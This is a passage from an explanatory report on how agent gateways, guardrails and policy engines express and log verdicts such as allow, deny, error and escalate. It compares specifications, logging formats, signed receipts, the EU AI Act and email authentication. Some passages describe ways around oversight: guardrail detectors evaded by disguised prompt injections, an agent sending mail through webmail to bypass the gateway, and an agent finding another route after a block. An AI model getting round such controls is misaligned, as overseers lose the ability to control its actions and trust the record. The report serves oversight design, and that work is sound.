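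Confusing the two editions could expose personal data. Suppose a policy written for the announced edition returns `allow` for an email, with an effect that removes a home address. A host built for the toolkit's edition isn't designed to check for effects, so unless something rejects the message as malformed, the host may act on `allow` and send the original with the address included. In the opposite case, a host built for the announced edition receives `transform`, which it doesn't recognize, and would probably report an error or block the email. A separate verdict is therefore safer, because a host that doesn't recognize it is less likely to treat it as permission.

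The separate verdict also has a drawback. Each reply contains only one verdict, so a policy can't return both `warn` and `transform`. If the company wants to redact a file and also warn the user that the recipient is new, it can put the warning in an optional message, but only `warn` requires the host to record or show the message. If the company wants a manager to approve the redacted version, it needs one evaluation that returns `transform` and another that returns `escalate`.

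Other parts of the toolkit do not yet reflect the change. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a version 1.0 draft, lists allow, deny, escalate and warn, but not transform.

Microsoft's conformance tests give the software kits for different programming languages the same snapshots and check that the verdicts are identical. This is useful for a company that moves an agent from Python to Node. But the kits all load the same core program, so agreement between them doesn't show that another developer could build a compatible engine from the specification alone. The tests also compare only verdicts, so they wouldn't detect a host that receives `deny` and runs the tool anyway.

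Some of Microsoft's partners make a similar point about enforcement. Aviatrix, a network security company that took part in the private preview, concluded that a shared standard is only as strong as the layer that enforces it. Aviatrix sells a firewall to do that enforcement, but the point also applies to hosts that don't use its product.

### Hook standards at OWASP and for MCP

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, has two related projects for hooks in agents. One of them, the *Agent Observability Standard*, is marked as a work in progress and describes a "guardian agent" that reviews an agent's steps and can deny or modify them. Joch's *Hooks (Instrument)*, the documentation of a product that implements the standard, lists three decisions: allow, deny and modify. The agent receives the reason for a deny, and after a modify it continues with the request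 the guardian returned.

Not every hook supports every decision. For example, a guardian can deny a search of a knowledge base but can't modify it. If only one of the documents is confidential, the guardian can't exclude that document from the search and has to block or allow the whole search.

The samples also use different field names. On the standard's main page, the guardian's verdict is in the `action` field, with values such as `MODIFY`. In OWASP's *Extend A2A*, which covers messages between agents, the field is `decision` and the value is a lower-case `allow`. The TypeScript sample on the main page blocks a tool call if `action` is `DENY`, rewrites it if `action` is `MODIFY`, and otherwise lets it continue. If it received `decision: "deny"`, it would find no `action` field and let the call continue, unless the library had converted the reply first. A developer can avoid this by blocking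 any call that doesn't receive an explicit allow.

Messages follow JSON-RPC, a general format in which a reply contains either a result or an error. Joch's *Schema crosswalk* lists the error types separately from the successful reply that carries the decision. The host can therefore distinguish a guardian that crashed and returned a JSON-RPC error from one that refused, but it still needs a rule for what to do next.

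The second project, the Agent Control Standard, became public at version 0.1.0 on May 27, 2026. It is separate from Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, which is also abbreviated ACS. Forkast reports that the security company Zenity developed the standard and that it came under OWASP in September. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes it as an open foundation for hooks and for policies that work across agent frameworks. It may be the Agent Observability Standard under a new name, since their goals and vocabulary closely match.

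Accounts of the Agent Control Standard's verdicts differ. The launch announcement, Business Wire's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, lists allow, deny and modify. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026), published less than a week later, lists permit, deny, modify, ask and defer. Fogel writes for Pillar, a security company that helped found the standard. A gateway developer who worked from the launch announcement would have no code for "ask" or "defer".

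A copy of the project's roadmap, published as Agent Control Standard, lists a sample guardian under version 1, and lists support for deny and modify in MCP, along with a sample agent that can carry out both, under version 3. A vendor who adopts the standard at 0.1.0 therefore gets definitions before there is a reference agent to test them against.

A proposal for the Model Context Protocol similarly defines interceptors, which process messages between an agent and its tools. Validators check messages and report findings with a severity level, while mutators change messages. The proposal also includes an audit mode and a `failOpen` setting, which controls whether a message continues when an interceptor fails.

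A standard name for this setting would help administrators find it in every product, but a failed check could still have different results. If two companies ran the same interceptor with opposite settings and the check timed out, one company's system would block an email that the other's would send.

### A banking protocol and two IETF drafts

BIAN, an association of banks and their technology suppliers, has published version 0.9 of its *Agent Governance Protocol*, which controls both the decision on an agent's action and its execution. The agent declares what it intends to do, proves that it has the authority and submits the action for evaluation. The possible outcomes are automatic approval, human sign-off, escalation and denial. A gate then runs the action only if it has passed every step, so a missing answer blocks it. BIAN also has a suite of more than 200 tests.

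The protocol is independent of the model and the agent framework. BIAN's *Introduction* explains that the contract is between the tools and BIAN's governance server. A bank could replace its agent without changing the contract, but every tool would have to work with the server.

BIAN and AuthZEN use HTTP status codes in conflicting ways. BIAN returns 201 and a signed receipt when an action passes the gate, and 403 and a structured error when it is rejected. AuthZEN returns 200 for a denial and uses 403 when something was wrong with the request to the policy engine. If a bank's gateway supports both and applies AuthZEN's meaning to a 403 from BIAN's server, it might report a fault in its own access rights to the team that manages them, even though the server had correctly refused a payment.

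Two individual authors have submitted drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after about six months unless the author renews it. Submission doesn't mean the IETF endorses the proposal.

Zagarella (2026), in *Assurance Governor*, argues that a yes-or-no verdict is enough when every action faces the same test, but not when safety or legal liability is at stake. The draft, which expires on February 25, 2027, proposes adjusting the required assurance to the agent's recent results. Requirements rise immediately after a failed verification and fall only after sustained success. For example, after an account-management agent fails a check, its next email might need more verification than an identical email sent the day before. The gateway would then need to receive the level of assurance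 required for that email, which "allow" doesn't specify.

*An External Verifier Contract for Agent Authorization Decisions* (Kondoju, 2026) defines a narrower contract, in which a host starts a separate program to check a proof of an agent's authority, passes it one request and reads back exactly one verdict, allow or deny. The draft, dated August 27, also covers how the host interprets exit codes, timeouts and malformed output. A small script can fail in these cases without producing a usable answer, so specifying them could remove much of the guesswork from connecting a new verifier. The contract doesn't cover what the proof means, and it has no verdict that tells the host to ask a person.

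### How the specifications express the four cases

None of these specifications has separate verdict values for all four of deny, error, abstain and escalate. ACAL comes closest on the first three. Microsoft's specification has an explicit value for escalate but none for abstain. ERC-8354, the blockchain proposal, separates a failed evaluation from a prohibition but has no value for holding an action.

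| Specification | Deny | Error | Abstain | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthZEN 1.0, final | `false` | HTTP error for a whole request; `false` for one item among several | No value | No value; the draft approval profile adds `access_request` to `false` |
| ACAL 1.0 and XACML 4.0, drafts | Deny | Indeterminate | NotApplicable | No value; an obligation could require approval |
| Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, preview | `deny` | `deny` with a `runtime_error:` reason | No value; the policy's author sets a default | `escalate` |
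| OWASP's Agent Observability Standard, in progress | deny | Separate JSON-RPC error | No value | No value |
| Agent Control Standard 0.1.0, as Fogel lists it | deny | No verdict value | No verdict value | ask |
| BIAN's protocol, version 0.9 | Status 403 with a structured error | The gate rejects the action | No separate outcome; the gate rejects the action | Human sign-off or escalation |
| Kondoju's draft | deny | Rules for exit codes, timeouts and malformed output | No value | No value |

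A verdict can pass through several of these formats on its way to the gateway, and its meaning can change even when every product follows its own specification. For example, the payments engine might use ACAL internally and return NotApplicable for an email. Its vendor's AuthZEN interface translates this into `false`, the more cautious of the two available values. The company's agent runs on a host that follows Microsoft's specification, and a small connector turns `false` into `deny`. The host then blocks the email and reports to the agent that the company refused it, although the payments engine neither permitted nor denied it.

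An error may still reach the host as an error, depending on whether the connector sends its questions one at a time or together. If it sends one question and gets an HTTP 500, it can report a failure, and the host receives `deny` with a `runtime_error:` reason. If it sends several together, the failed one comes back as `false`, and the connector may pass it on as an ordinary refusal. The payments engine's vendor could preserve both distinctions by adding a field to the AuthZEN context, but the connector's developer would have to know the field's name and what its values mean.

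## Recording verdicts so that an overseer can read them

Suppose a customer complains months later that the former accountant has a copy of the file. An employee opens the gateway's log and finds one line for the email, with the word "allow". The line doesn't show whether the company's rules permitted this recipient or the gateway let the email through because the policy engine timed out.

### What a record has to contain

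To reconstruct what happened to the email, the employee needs five facts:

- the verdict, in the words of the tool that produced it as well as in any translation
- the reason for it, such as the rule that matched
- the version of the policy that applied on that day
- whether the check completed
- whether the email went out

It is easy to forget to record the policy version. If the agent sent the email in April and the company added the rule against emailing blocked contacts in May, the policy engine correctly permitted it.

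An incident investigator studies one action and can read a written explanation, but an auditor counting thousands of verdicts needs fields with fixed values. A regulator may also have to compare companies that bought different products, so the values have to mean the same thing in every product.

### One day with four denial rates

Suppose the company's agents propose 200 emails in a day. The gateway enforces the established rules, runs one new rule in audit-only mode, and is set to fail closed. Its log has one field for the result.

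| What happened | Emails | Word in the log | Check completed | Email sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rules permitted the email | 160 | allow | Yes | Yes |
| An enforced rule refused it | 10 | deny | Yes | No |
| Only the trial rule refused it | 20 | deny | Yes | Yes |
| The policy engine timed out | 10 | deny | No | No |

The denial rate depends on which of these lines the auditor counts.

| Lines counted as denials | Calculation | Rate |
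|---|---|---|
| Enforced refusals | 10 / 200 | 5% |
| Enforced refusals and timeouts | 20 / 200 | 10% |
| Enforced and audit-only refusals | 30 / 200 | 15% |
| Every line with the word "deny" | 40 / 200 | 20% |

The 10% figure is the share of emails that the gateway stopped, which a sales manager might want to know. The 15% figure estimates the share it would stop if the company enforced the trial rule. The 20% figure is the easiest to compute and the least useful, because it mixes emails that went out with emails that nobody checked.

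Errors also distort trends. Suppose an outage the next day raises timeouts from 10 to 50, blocking 40 emails that would otherwise have gone out. The log now has 80 "deny" lines and the rate doubles to 40%, although the agents proposed the same emails as before. A regulator who saw only the rate might conclude that the agents had started breaking the rules twice as often.

### OpenTelemetry's guardrail spans

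OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its basic record, the span, describes one timed operation, such as a tool call, and carries named attributes. Spans can contain other spans, so the record of a tool call can include a record of each check on it.

One proposal to the project would add a span that records the decision from a guardrail check as allow, deny, modify, warn or audit. Recording the trial rule's 20 refusals as "audit" would keep them out of the count of denials. But "audit" replaces the verdict, so an auditor couldn't tell from the record whether the rule would have blocked the email or removed an address from it.

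None of the five decisions covers a check that itself failed. OpenTelemetry spans have a separate status that can be set to "error", and a product could use it to record such failures. Mend, which publishes a guardrail library, sets the status to error only when the guardrail itself raises an unhandled exception, and counts a block as a successful check. This separates blocks from crashes, but a guardrail that catches its own timeout and returns "block" would still appear to have worked.

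Microsoft's own monitoring library has a similar guardrail span. It records each finding, such as hate speech with a score of 0.95, as its own event, separate from the decision. However, the sample code opens the span with the decision `ALLOW`, runs the check and then changes the decision to `DENY`. If the check crashed before the change, the record could be left with an `ALLOW` that no evaluation produced. An auditor would have to read the decision together with the span's status.

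In May 2026 the developer eeee2345 submitted a rival set of attributes to the project in *OTEP*. Its text, *Agent threat detection semantic conventions*, has attributes for the matched rule, the rule set and its version, a severity, and an action, which is `allow`, `block`, `warn` or `ask`. It rejects recording detections as errors because that would confuse failures with policy decisions. But it lets each framework choose whether a blocked operation also carries an error type, so a search for errors could still return refusals.

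Under the rival proposal, the action for a trial rule also has to reflect what the enforcing software did, so a log-only check should report `allow` and leave the rule and severity to show what it found. In the invented log, the 20 trial refusals would become 20 allows with a rule attached, and a dashboard that counted only actions would not show them. The proposal has no value for changed content either, because eeee2345 feared that finer values would lead vendors to diverge. A gateway that redacted the customer's file would probably have to record `allow` or `warn`.

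The rival proposal closed on the day it opened. A member of the project explained that OpenTelemetry doesn't generally use that kind of document for naming conventions. eeee2345 agreed to continue in the separate repository for generative AI. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms that the project no longer maintains these conventions in their old location.

The conventions still had no guardrail span as of late summer, after the move to a new repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that on August 21 the new repository had the status "Development" and no official release. The operations Wang lists include model calls, planning, retrieval and running tools, but no guardrail check. A guardrail could record a finding in the standard event for evaluation results, which has a score, a label and an explanation, but those fields don't record what the gateway did about the finding.

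Vendors have meanwhile chosen their own names. NVIDIA, for example, records `rail.stop=True` when a rail blocks a request. A company that runs NVIDIA's rails beside Microsoft's library can send both sets of spans to one monitoring system, but someone has to write a translation between the two sets of names before counting the denials.

### Action and disposition in OCSF

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security logs that AWS, Splunk and other companies launched in 2022. It wasn't designed for agents, but it has separate fields for two things that the invented log mixes. The `action_id` field records whether a security control allowed, denied, observed or modified an activity, and also has values for unknown and other. The `disposition_id` field describes the outcome in more detail, with more than two dozen values such as Blocked, Quarantined, Logged and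 Error.

Together, the two fields can keep the emails apart:

| Email | Action | Disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by an enforced rule | Denied | Blocked |
| Refused only by the trial rule | Observed | Logged |
| Engine timed out, gateway failed closed | Denied | Error |
| Engine timed out, gateway failed open | Allowed | Error |

This is one reasonable mapping, and another vendor could choose differently. For example, a vendor could record a timeout as Denied and Blocked, which would be accurate about the email but hide the failure. Some dispositions also overlap, since Blocked, Rejected and Dropped could all describe an email that the gateway refused to send. OCSF has no disposition for an abstention, so an engine whose rules don't cover email would have to use "No Action" or "Other", or record the explanation in a text field.

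### Signed receipts

An outsider can rely on a log only if they trust the company that keeps it. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), another individual IETF draft, proposes a record that an outsider can check. Its latest version expires on March 2, 2027.

To make a receipt, the gateway writes the decision, the tool's name, the time and other details in a fixed format, with sorted field names and no spaces, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It then signs those bytes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the content hasn't changed, without contacting the gateway. The verifier has to get the public key from somewhere other than the receipt, since a forger could include their own key.

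The draft changed considerably between March and August 2026.

| Subject | First version, March | Latest version, August |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | `allow`, `deny`, `rate_limit` | Adds `require_approval` |
| Policy version | Optional fingerprint of the policy, with no method for computing it | Optional fingerprint, with an exact method |
| Old receipts | Verifiers should reject them, by default after 24 hours | The limit covers only live use, not audits |
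| Order of receipts | No link between them | Each receipt can contain a fingerprint of the one before |
| Execution | Not discussed | A decision is not evidence that the action ran |

The original age limit would have made the receipts nearly useless to an auditor, because a verifier that followed it would reject everything from the previous month.

The new method of computing the policy fingerprint lets an outsider confirm which rules applied. The gateway's owner publishes the policy files, and anyone can compute the fingerprint from them and compare it with the one in the receipt. The method fingerprints each file separately because joining them first would give files containing "ab" and "c" the same result as files containing "a" and "bc".

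`rate_limit` gives a used-up quota its own value, which ERC-8354 lacks. But there is still no value for abstention or for a check that could not be completed. If the policy engine times out, the gateway could sign `deny` with a reason code such as `engine_timeout`. The draft gives only examples of reason codes and makes the field optional, so another company's software might not recognise the code.

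Farley also warns that `allow` does not prove that a tool ran. To prove that it did, the gateway has to issue another receipt after the tool returns. The draft defines six types of receipt, but none for a completed action. Instead, it identifies a receipt for a completed action by the presence of two fields, the tool's running time and the state of its sandbox. The sandbox field is unreliable for this purpose because the draft elsewhere defines it as the state at the time of the decision.

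Another optional field holds a reference that helps an investigator connect the verdicts of several tools. The content guardrail and the policy engine can each compute this reference from the agent's identity, the type of action, the permissions it needs and the time, and their references match if all four inputs match. The reference doesn't cover the recipient or the attachment, and for privacy the receipts must not contain the tool's arguments. To show that the verdict concerned that attachment, an investigator would need the original email and a fingerprint of it in the receipt. The draft lets the gateway add the first 256 characters of the fingerprinted content, which in an email could easily reveal the recipient that the privacy rule is meant to hide.

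### A valid signature on an unclear verdict

Farley's format also appears in a proposal for in-toto, a framework for signed statements about how software was made. in-toto's *Predicate type* refers to the draft and the same sample software, but its decisions are `allow`, `deny` and `alert`. GitHub shows that the request to add it was closed without being merged.

Several values have no exact equivalent when a program converts receipts between the two formats. `rate_limit` and `require_approval` would probably become `deny`, and the record would no longer show that the agent only had to wait. In the other direction, `alert` could become `allow`, but the in-toto proposal does not define whether an action goes ahead after an alert. The required policy field holds only a name, such as "development-safe", which a company could keep while rewriting the rules, and the fingerprint that would reveal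 the change is optional.

The proposal's examples use the same verdicts for different things. In one, a sensor in a wine shipment measures 22.4°C, above the limit of 18°C, and the receipt contains `deny`. The wine is already warm, so there is no action to stop. In another, `allow` summarises a session of 47 tool calls, none of which was denied. An auditor counting `allow` receipts would count this summary as another permitted action.

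All of these receipts could carry valid signatures. A signature shows which key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but the verdict can still be wrong or ambiguous. For example, if an adapter turns a timeout into `deny` before the gateway signs the record, the signature will be valid but the verdict will be wrong.

Farley makes the same point about evidence. A receipt can list the grounds for a decision, for example that the company had the right to share the data, and name an outside authority as the source. The gateway's signature proves only that the gateway asserted this. For the claim to count as independent support, the authority must sign it too, with a key that the reader obtained separately and has reason to believe the gateway doesn't control. Even then, the authority has confirmed only the claim about the data, not the decision to send this email.

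Signatures can't prove that a set of receipts is complete either. Suppose a chain has ten receipts and the tenth records the email to the former accountant. Deleting the fourth would be noticeable, because the fifth would no longer match the one before it, but deleting the tenth would leave a valid chain of nine. An auditor can detect that deletion only if the gateway has sent a signed count and the latest fingerprint to a place where the company can't later change them. The company could still show different chains to two auditors, who would notice only if they compared them.

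### Record-keeping duties in the EU AI Act

The in-toto proposal presents signed receipts as evidence for Article 12 of the EU AI Act. That article requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but it doesn't require signatures. The logs have to help identify situations where the system may present a risk, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor how it operates.

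Under Articles 19 and 26, both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep whichever of these logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 21 lets authorities request the provider's logs. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes interpreting its output correctly, overriding that output and stopping the system. A person who can't tell a refusal from a timeout would have difficulty interpreting the output correctly.

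These duties cover only high-risk systems. They usually wouldn't apply to an agent that emails customer files, but they usually would to one that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the starting date for such uses. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, they agreed to postpone the start to August 2, 2028.

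None of these articles prescribes a vocabulary for verdicts. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, it leaves the fields to the provider. Article 12 arguably covers a timeout that let an action through, since the timeout may reveal a risk, but it doesn't require the log to distinguish the timeout from an approval. Two providers could therefore keep the required logs for the same 200 actions, yet an authority could calculate a denial rate of 5% from one log and 20% from the other.

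## Does trustworthy oversight need a shared verdict contract?

A verdict contract would remove the difference between those two logs. It would specify the possible verdicts, what each one asserts and what the receiver has to do about it, and every vendor would follow it. But somebody would have to write the contract, and vendors would have to change products that already work. The case for going to that trouble depends on five claims:

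1. Companies use checking tools from several makers.
2. Translating verdicts between those tools loses distinctions.
3. The losses make gateways act wrongly or make records unreadable.
4. Companies can't repair this at a reasonable cost with their own adapters.
5. Vendors would adopt a contract, and their products would obey it.

### How mixed the tools are

*Interceptors for MCP* (Degiorgio and Chan, 2026), written by two employees of the financial data company Bloomberg, describes an "MxN Middleware Crisis", the problem of connecting many tools to many hosts. It lists Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Claude Code hooks and OpenAI's guardrails among the systems for intercepting what agents do. Microsoft has reported similar mixtures of systems among its customers. The products the two companies had in mind do return different verdicts, but both companies were promoting a common format at the time,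 so they had a reason to stress the problem.

Buying everything from one vendor doesn't guarantee a single set of verdicts. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026) describes an architecture that covers nine areas of governance and connects written policies with enforcement and audit evidence. But Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can consult both Open Policy Agent and Cedar, which differ in how they report that no rule applied or that evaluation failed.

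Buying from one vendor also doesn't help when agents work across companies. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) distinguishes agents that stay inside one organisation, where existing access controls apply, from those that span several organisations or platforms, where there may be no single authority. If the customer's accountant also uses an agent with its own gateway, neither firm can choose the other's tools.

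### What translation errors have done

A tool can translate four verdicts into a two-value format without losing information if a second field carries the rest. But such fields are often optional, or only one vendor knows what their contents mean.

The cases in earlier sections mostly blocked legitimate work or confused the people investigating them. Apache APISIX reported an outage when both servers were working, the MCP Ruby library treated a request for wider permissions as a permanent failure, and programs could sort denials from Microsoft's toolkit only by matching parts of their English text.

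No forbidden action went ahead in any of these three cases, and individual cases can't show how often such errors happen. The VeriWeave experiment found that 21% of cases were wrongly allowed without deny precedence, but it measured a combining rule inside one system.

A company can measure the problem in its own gateway. Three checking tools that can each permit, refuse, abstain or time out produce 4³ = 64 combinations of results. A script could force each combination in a test environment and compare the log with what the gateway did.

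The effect on records is easier to demonstrate. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies or security controls, without instruction from the operator or an attacker. Identifying such an incident depends on knowing what a control did.

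Suppose the log shows "deny" for the email to the former accountant, but he received the file anyway. If the gateway blocked the email and the agent found another route to the mail server, this could be a control incident. If the rule was in audit-only mode, the gateway sent the email as its administrator intended. An investigator needs to know which happened before deciding whether to notify the government. Such notification is one of the ten voluntary practices the agencies recommend.

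### One gateway that owns the translation

A company with one gateway can reasonably argue that it doesn't need an industry-wide verdict contract. If it uses three tools, it needs three adapters, and a shared contract would only add a fourth. Its own engineers also know how much harm a leaked file or a blocked email would do, so they can choose mappings that suit the company.

This works as long as each product's reply contains the distinctions the adapter needs to pass on.

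| Product | What the company wants to know | Can an adapter find out from the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Did a rule fail? | Yes, from the list of errors |
| Google's Model Armor | Did the filters run? | Yes, from a separate field |
| Envoy, default status code | Did the service refuse, or did the check fail? | No |
| Open Policy Agent, with a default of `false` | Did the user lack permission, or was the data in the wrong format? | Not from the value alone |
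| Microsoft's Agent OS engine, built to Section 14.3 | Did the engine skip a failed backend? | No |

A careful adapter is enough for Cedar and Model Armor. For the other tools, the company has to change the settings, find the missing information in another log or persuade the vendor to add a field. A contract would help most with these tools, because it would require the vendor to expose that information.

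The work of maintaining adapters is a weaker argument for a contract, at least for one company. Suppose three vendors each change their reply format twice a year, and each change takes a developer two days. That is 12 days a year, which most companies could manage. But if 1,000 companies use the same tools, they spend 12,000 days on nearly the same work, and some will interpret timeouts differently.

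Ambiguous denials can create more work than the adapters do. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions a day, about 300 had an unfinished check. If employees spend five minutes finding out why each of those was blocked, that takes 25 hours of work a day. The actual total would be higher, because they would also have to open genuine refusals to find the 300.

### Whether true or false is enough

A simpler rule, running an action only after a clear permit, provides much of the safety benefit. A gateway that follows it can treat a refusal, an abstention and a timeout alike, so it needs only one bit (permit or no permit) and its developers can test it quickly. For a company mainly worried about leaking customers' files, this is a strong argument against a longer list of verdicts.

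The rule stops the email but doesn't help the agent decide what to do next. In the LeanGuard tests, about 82% of the stopped calls might have become acceptable after another step, and a bare `false` doesn't distinguish those calls from the rest.

The gateway could send every `false` to a person, but that would mix outages and expired logins with decisions that need human judgement. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns of the same approval fatigue that Anthropic described, and compares it to attacks that flood someone with login prompts until they accept one. A separate value for errors would let the gateway retry a failed check before interrupting anyone.

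Blocking an action isn't always safe. If a guardrail blocks an agent from halting a faulty payment run, the payments continue. The company might want to respect a refusal but let the halt proceed if the check timed out. It can't write that rule if the verdict is only "allow" or "block", because a refusal and a timeout would both be recorded as "block".

A boolean verdict that fails closed is enough to prevent most unwanted actions, but it is a poor basis for recovery, approval and later investigation, which are also parts of oversight.

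### Good reasons for tools to differ

Guardrails, policy engines and approval services do different jobs, and making them all return the same reply could discard the information that makes each one useful. In Degiorgio and Chan's examples, one message validator returns "Blocked" when it finds a social security number, and another returns "Blocked" when a data file is missing a comma. The agent can add the comma itself, but it may never be allowed to disclose the number.

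A contract can leave these differences in the reason field and standardise only the verdict. It also doesn't require every engine to use the same rules, since two engines with different rule languages could still return the same value when a check fails. Shared rule languages are a separate problem. The ODI's *Machine-readable governance* describes a project, announced in September 2026, to test whether existing vocabularies can express limits on how agents use data.

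An early standard can also make a poor design permanent. In Degiorgio and Chan's interceptor design, tools that change outgoing data run one after another, and then the validators run in parallel. This order ensures that nothing rewrites the data after the validators approve it. But it fails in the earlier example of the former accountant, because the redactor removes the blocked address before the policy engine can check it. If MCP adopted this order without an exception, every conforming product would have the same weakness.

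The best protection against this is to standardise very little and leave room for additions. For example, a contract could require gateways to treat any value they don't recognise as "no permission". If a later version added a "hold" verdict, old gateways would block the action. They would also block actions allowed under new kinds of permission, such as "allow for the next hour", which is inconvenient but much safer than guessing.

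### Shared labels and weak detectors

A policy engine's "deny" can follow exactly from a written rule, but a guardrail's "deny" is often a classifier's guess. If both have the same label, people may trust the guess too much, and tests of guardrails suggest this is a serious concern.

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested six systems that detect attempts to manipulate a model, including products from Microsoft and Meta. They disguised attacks, for example by inserting special characters into the text, and in some cases every disguised attack got past the detector.

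Detectors can also raise too many false alarms. In *PIGuard*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 339 harmless texts containing words that often appear in attacks, such as "ignore". Leading detectors' accuracy fell to around 60% on these texts, so a detector at that level wrongly flags about 136 of them. The texts were chosen to be difficult and newer detectors may do better, so a company shouldn't expect this false-alarm rate in ordinary use.

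Even a much better detector produces many wrong denials when harmful files are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 files must not leave the company, and a guardrail catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag 90 files and wrongly flag 495.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful files | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 harmless files | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged files, about 15%, are harmful. If the guardrail returned "deny" for every flagged file, an auditor might read the log as 585 attempted leaks.

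A contract can reduce this risk by requiring classifiers to return findings and leaving the verdict to a policy, as Microsoft's Agent Control Specification does with its annotations. The record would then show that a rule blocked the file because a classifier had flagged it. A vendor could also publish the detector's error rates and the texts used to measure them. Those rates would be a poor guide to how well the detector catches an attacker's new disguises, so people would have to remember that "no match" is a weaker claim than "safe".

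### What email authentication shows

Email servers have exchanged standard verdicts for years. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the sending server is on it. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF)* (Wong and Schlitt, 2006) listed seven possible results, and *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) kept all seven when SPF moved from an experiment to the standards track.

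| SPF result | Meaning | Closest verdict for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass | The domain's owner authorises this server | Allow |
| fail | The owner does not authorise it | Deny |
| softfail | The owner probably does not authorise it | Deny with less certainty |
| neutral | The owner takes no position | Abstain |
| none | The receiver found no SPF record | Abstain |
| temperror | A temporary fault stopped the check | Error: retry |
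| permerror | The receiver can't interpret the owner's record | Error: someone has to repair it |

SPF's two error values are especially useful because they separate temporary errors from permanent ones. If a policy engine used them, the gateway could retry after a temporary error and send a permanent one to the person who maintains the rules. Few of the agent tools described earlier make this distinction in a machine-readable field.

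Kitterman separates the meaning of each result from advice on how to handle it. After a fail, the receiver decides whether to reject the message or deliver it with a mark. After a temperror, it can accept the message or ask the sender to try again later. But it must treat neutral the same as none, because otherwise domain owners who wanted to try SPF cautiously would risk worse treatment than those who published nothing.

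Another specification, *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status* (Kucherawy, 2019), defines a standard line that a mail server can add to a message to report the results of its checks. Filters and mail programs can use this line to sort messages or inform users, even when a different company made the server.

The 2009 version of this header used `hardfail` for the result that SPF called `fail`, and a separate correction followed in 2012. If two closely related email standards could have mismatched labels, agent products probably will too. A public registry at least gives engineers a place to correct them.

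The label also didn't establish whether a message was trustworthy. A spammer can buy a domain, publish a valid SPF record and get a pass for every message. A pass shows only that the domain authorised the server, so the receiver still needs a spam filter. A clean guardrail scan has a similar limit.

Email authentication took years to spread and eventually needed pressure from large mailbox providers. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail. Those that didn't risked losing access to a large share of their customers' inboxes.

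### What compliance scanners show

The Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF), from NIST, is closer to an auditor's problem. Organisations use it to write security checklists and to record the results when a scanner checks a computer against them. Version 1.2 has nine results for a rule:

- `pass` and `fail` report whether the computer meets the rule.
- `fixed` means that it failed but the tool has since repaired the setting.
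- `error` means that the scanner could not finish the check, for example because it lacked the necessary privileges.
- `unknown` means that the scanner ran into a problem and can't tell what the result is.
- `notapplicable` means that the rule doesn't concern this computer.
- `notchecked` means that the checking engine did not evaluate the rule.
- `notselected` means that the organisation left the rule out of this scan.
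- `informational` means that the scanner collected information without judging compliance.

An auditor can therefore tell an insecure setting from one the scanner had no permission to read. The organisation still chooses which rules to include, how much weight to give each one and whether to disconnect a computer that fails.

A summary score can hide the difference between a failed check and one that could not be completed. XCCDF's scoring methods give no points to a rule that ends in `error`, just like a rule that ends in `fail`. A computer that passes 180 of 200 equally weighted rules, fails 10 and has errors on the other 10 therefore scores 90%. If an administrator then gives the scanner the right privileges and all 10 unread settings turn out to be correct, the score rises to 95%, although the computer is no more secure. An auditor can work this out because the file still contains the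 separate results, but could not do so from a log that contains only "deny".

NIST also created a validation programme for the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP), the group of formats that includes XCCDF, in which accredited laboratories test scanners against published requirements. In 2008, the US government directed its agencies to use validated scanners for certain desktop settings, which gave vendors a commercial reason to get their scanners validated.

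The tests gave buyers evidence, beyond the vendor's own assurance, that a scanner handled the formats correctly, but they did not ensure that anyone would repair an insecure computer. If a verdict contract for agents included the receiver's duties, its tests would also need to check whether a gateway stops the tool after a refusal.

### Whether vendors would follow a contract

Large mailbox providers backed standards for email authentication, and a government buyer backed them for compliance scanners. Agent tools have several competing specifications but so far no comparable requirement to use one of them. Vendors may also see little benefit in making their products easier to replace. The makers of widely used agent hosts could change this by accepting only guardrails that return a common set of values, and large customers could ask for the same in their contracts.

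Even full adoption would leave some actions unchecked. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues point out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that agents that operate a browser or computer screen directly can bypass authorization controls built for software interfaces. In the email example, the agent could open webmail and click "Send". The gateway would never receive a call to the email tool, so no policy engine would return a verdict. The company would also have to restrict the browser or the mail account.

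### Three possible remedies

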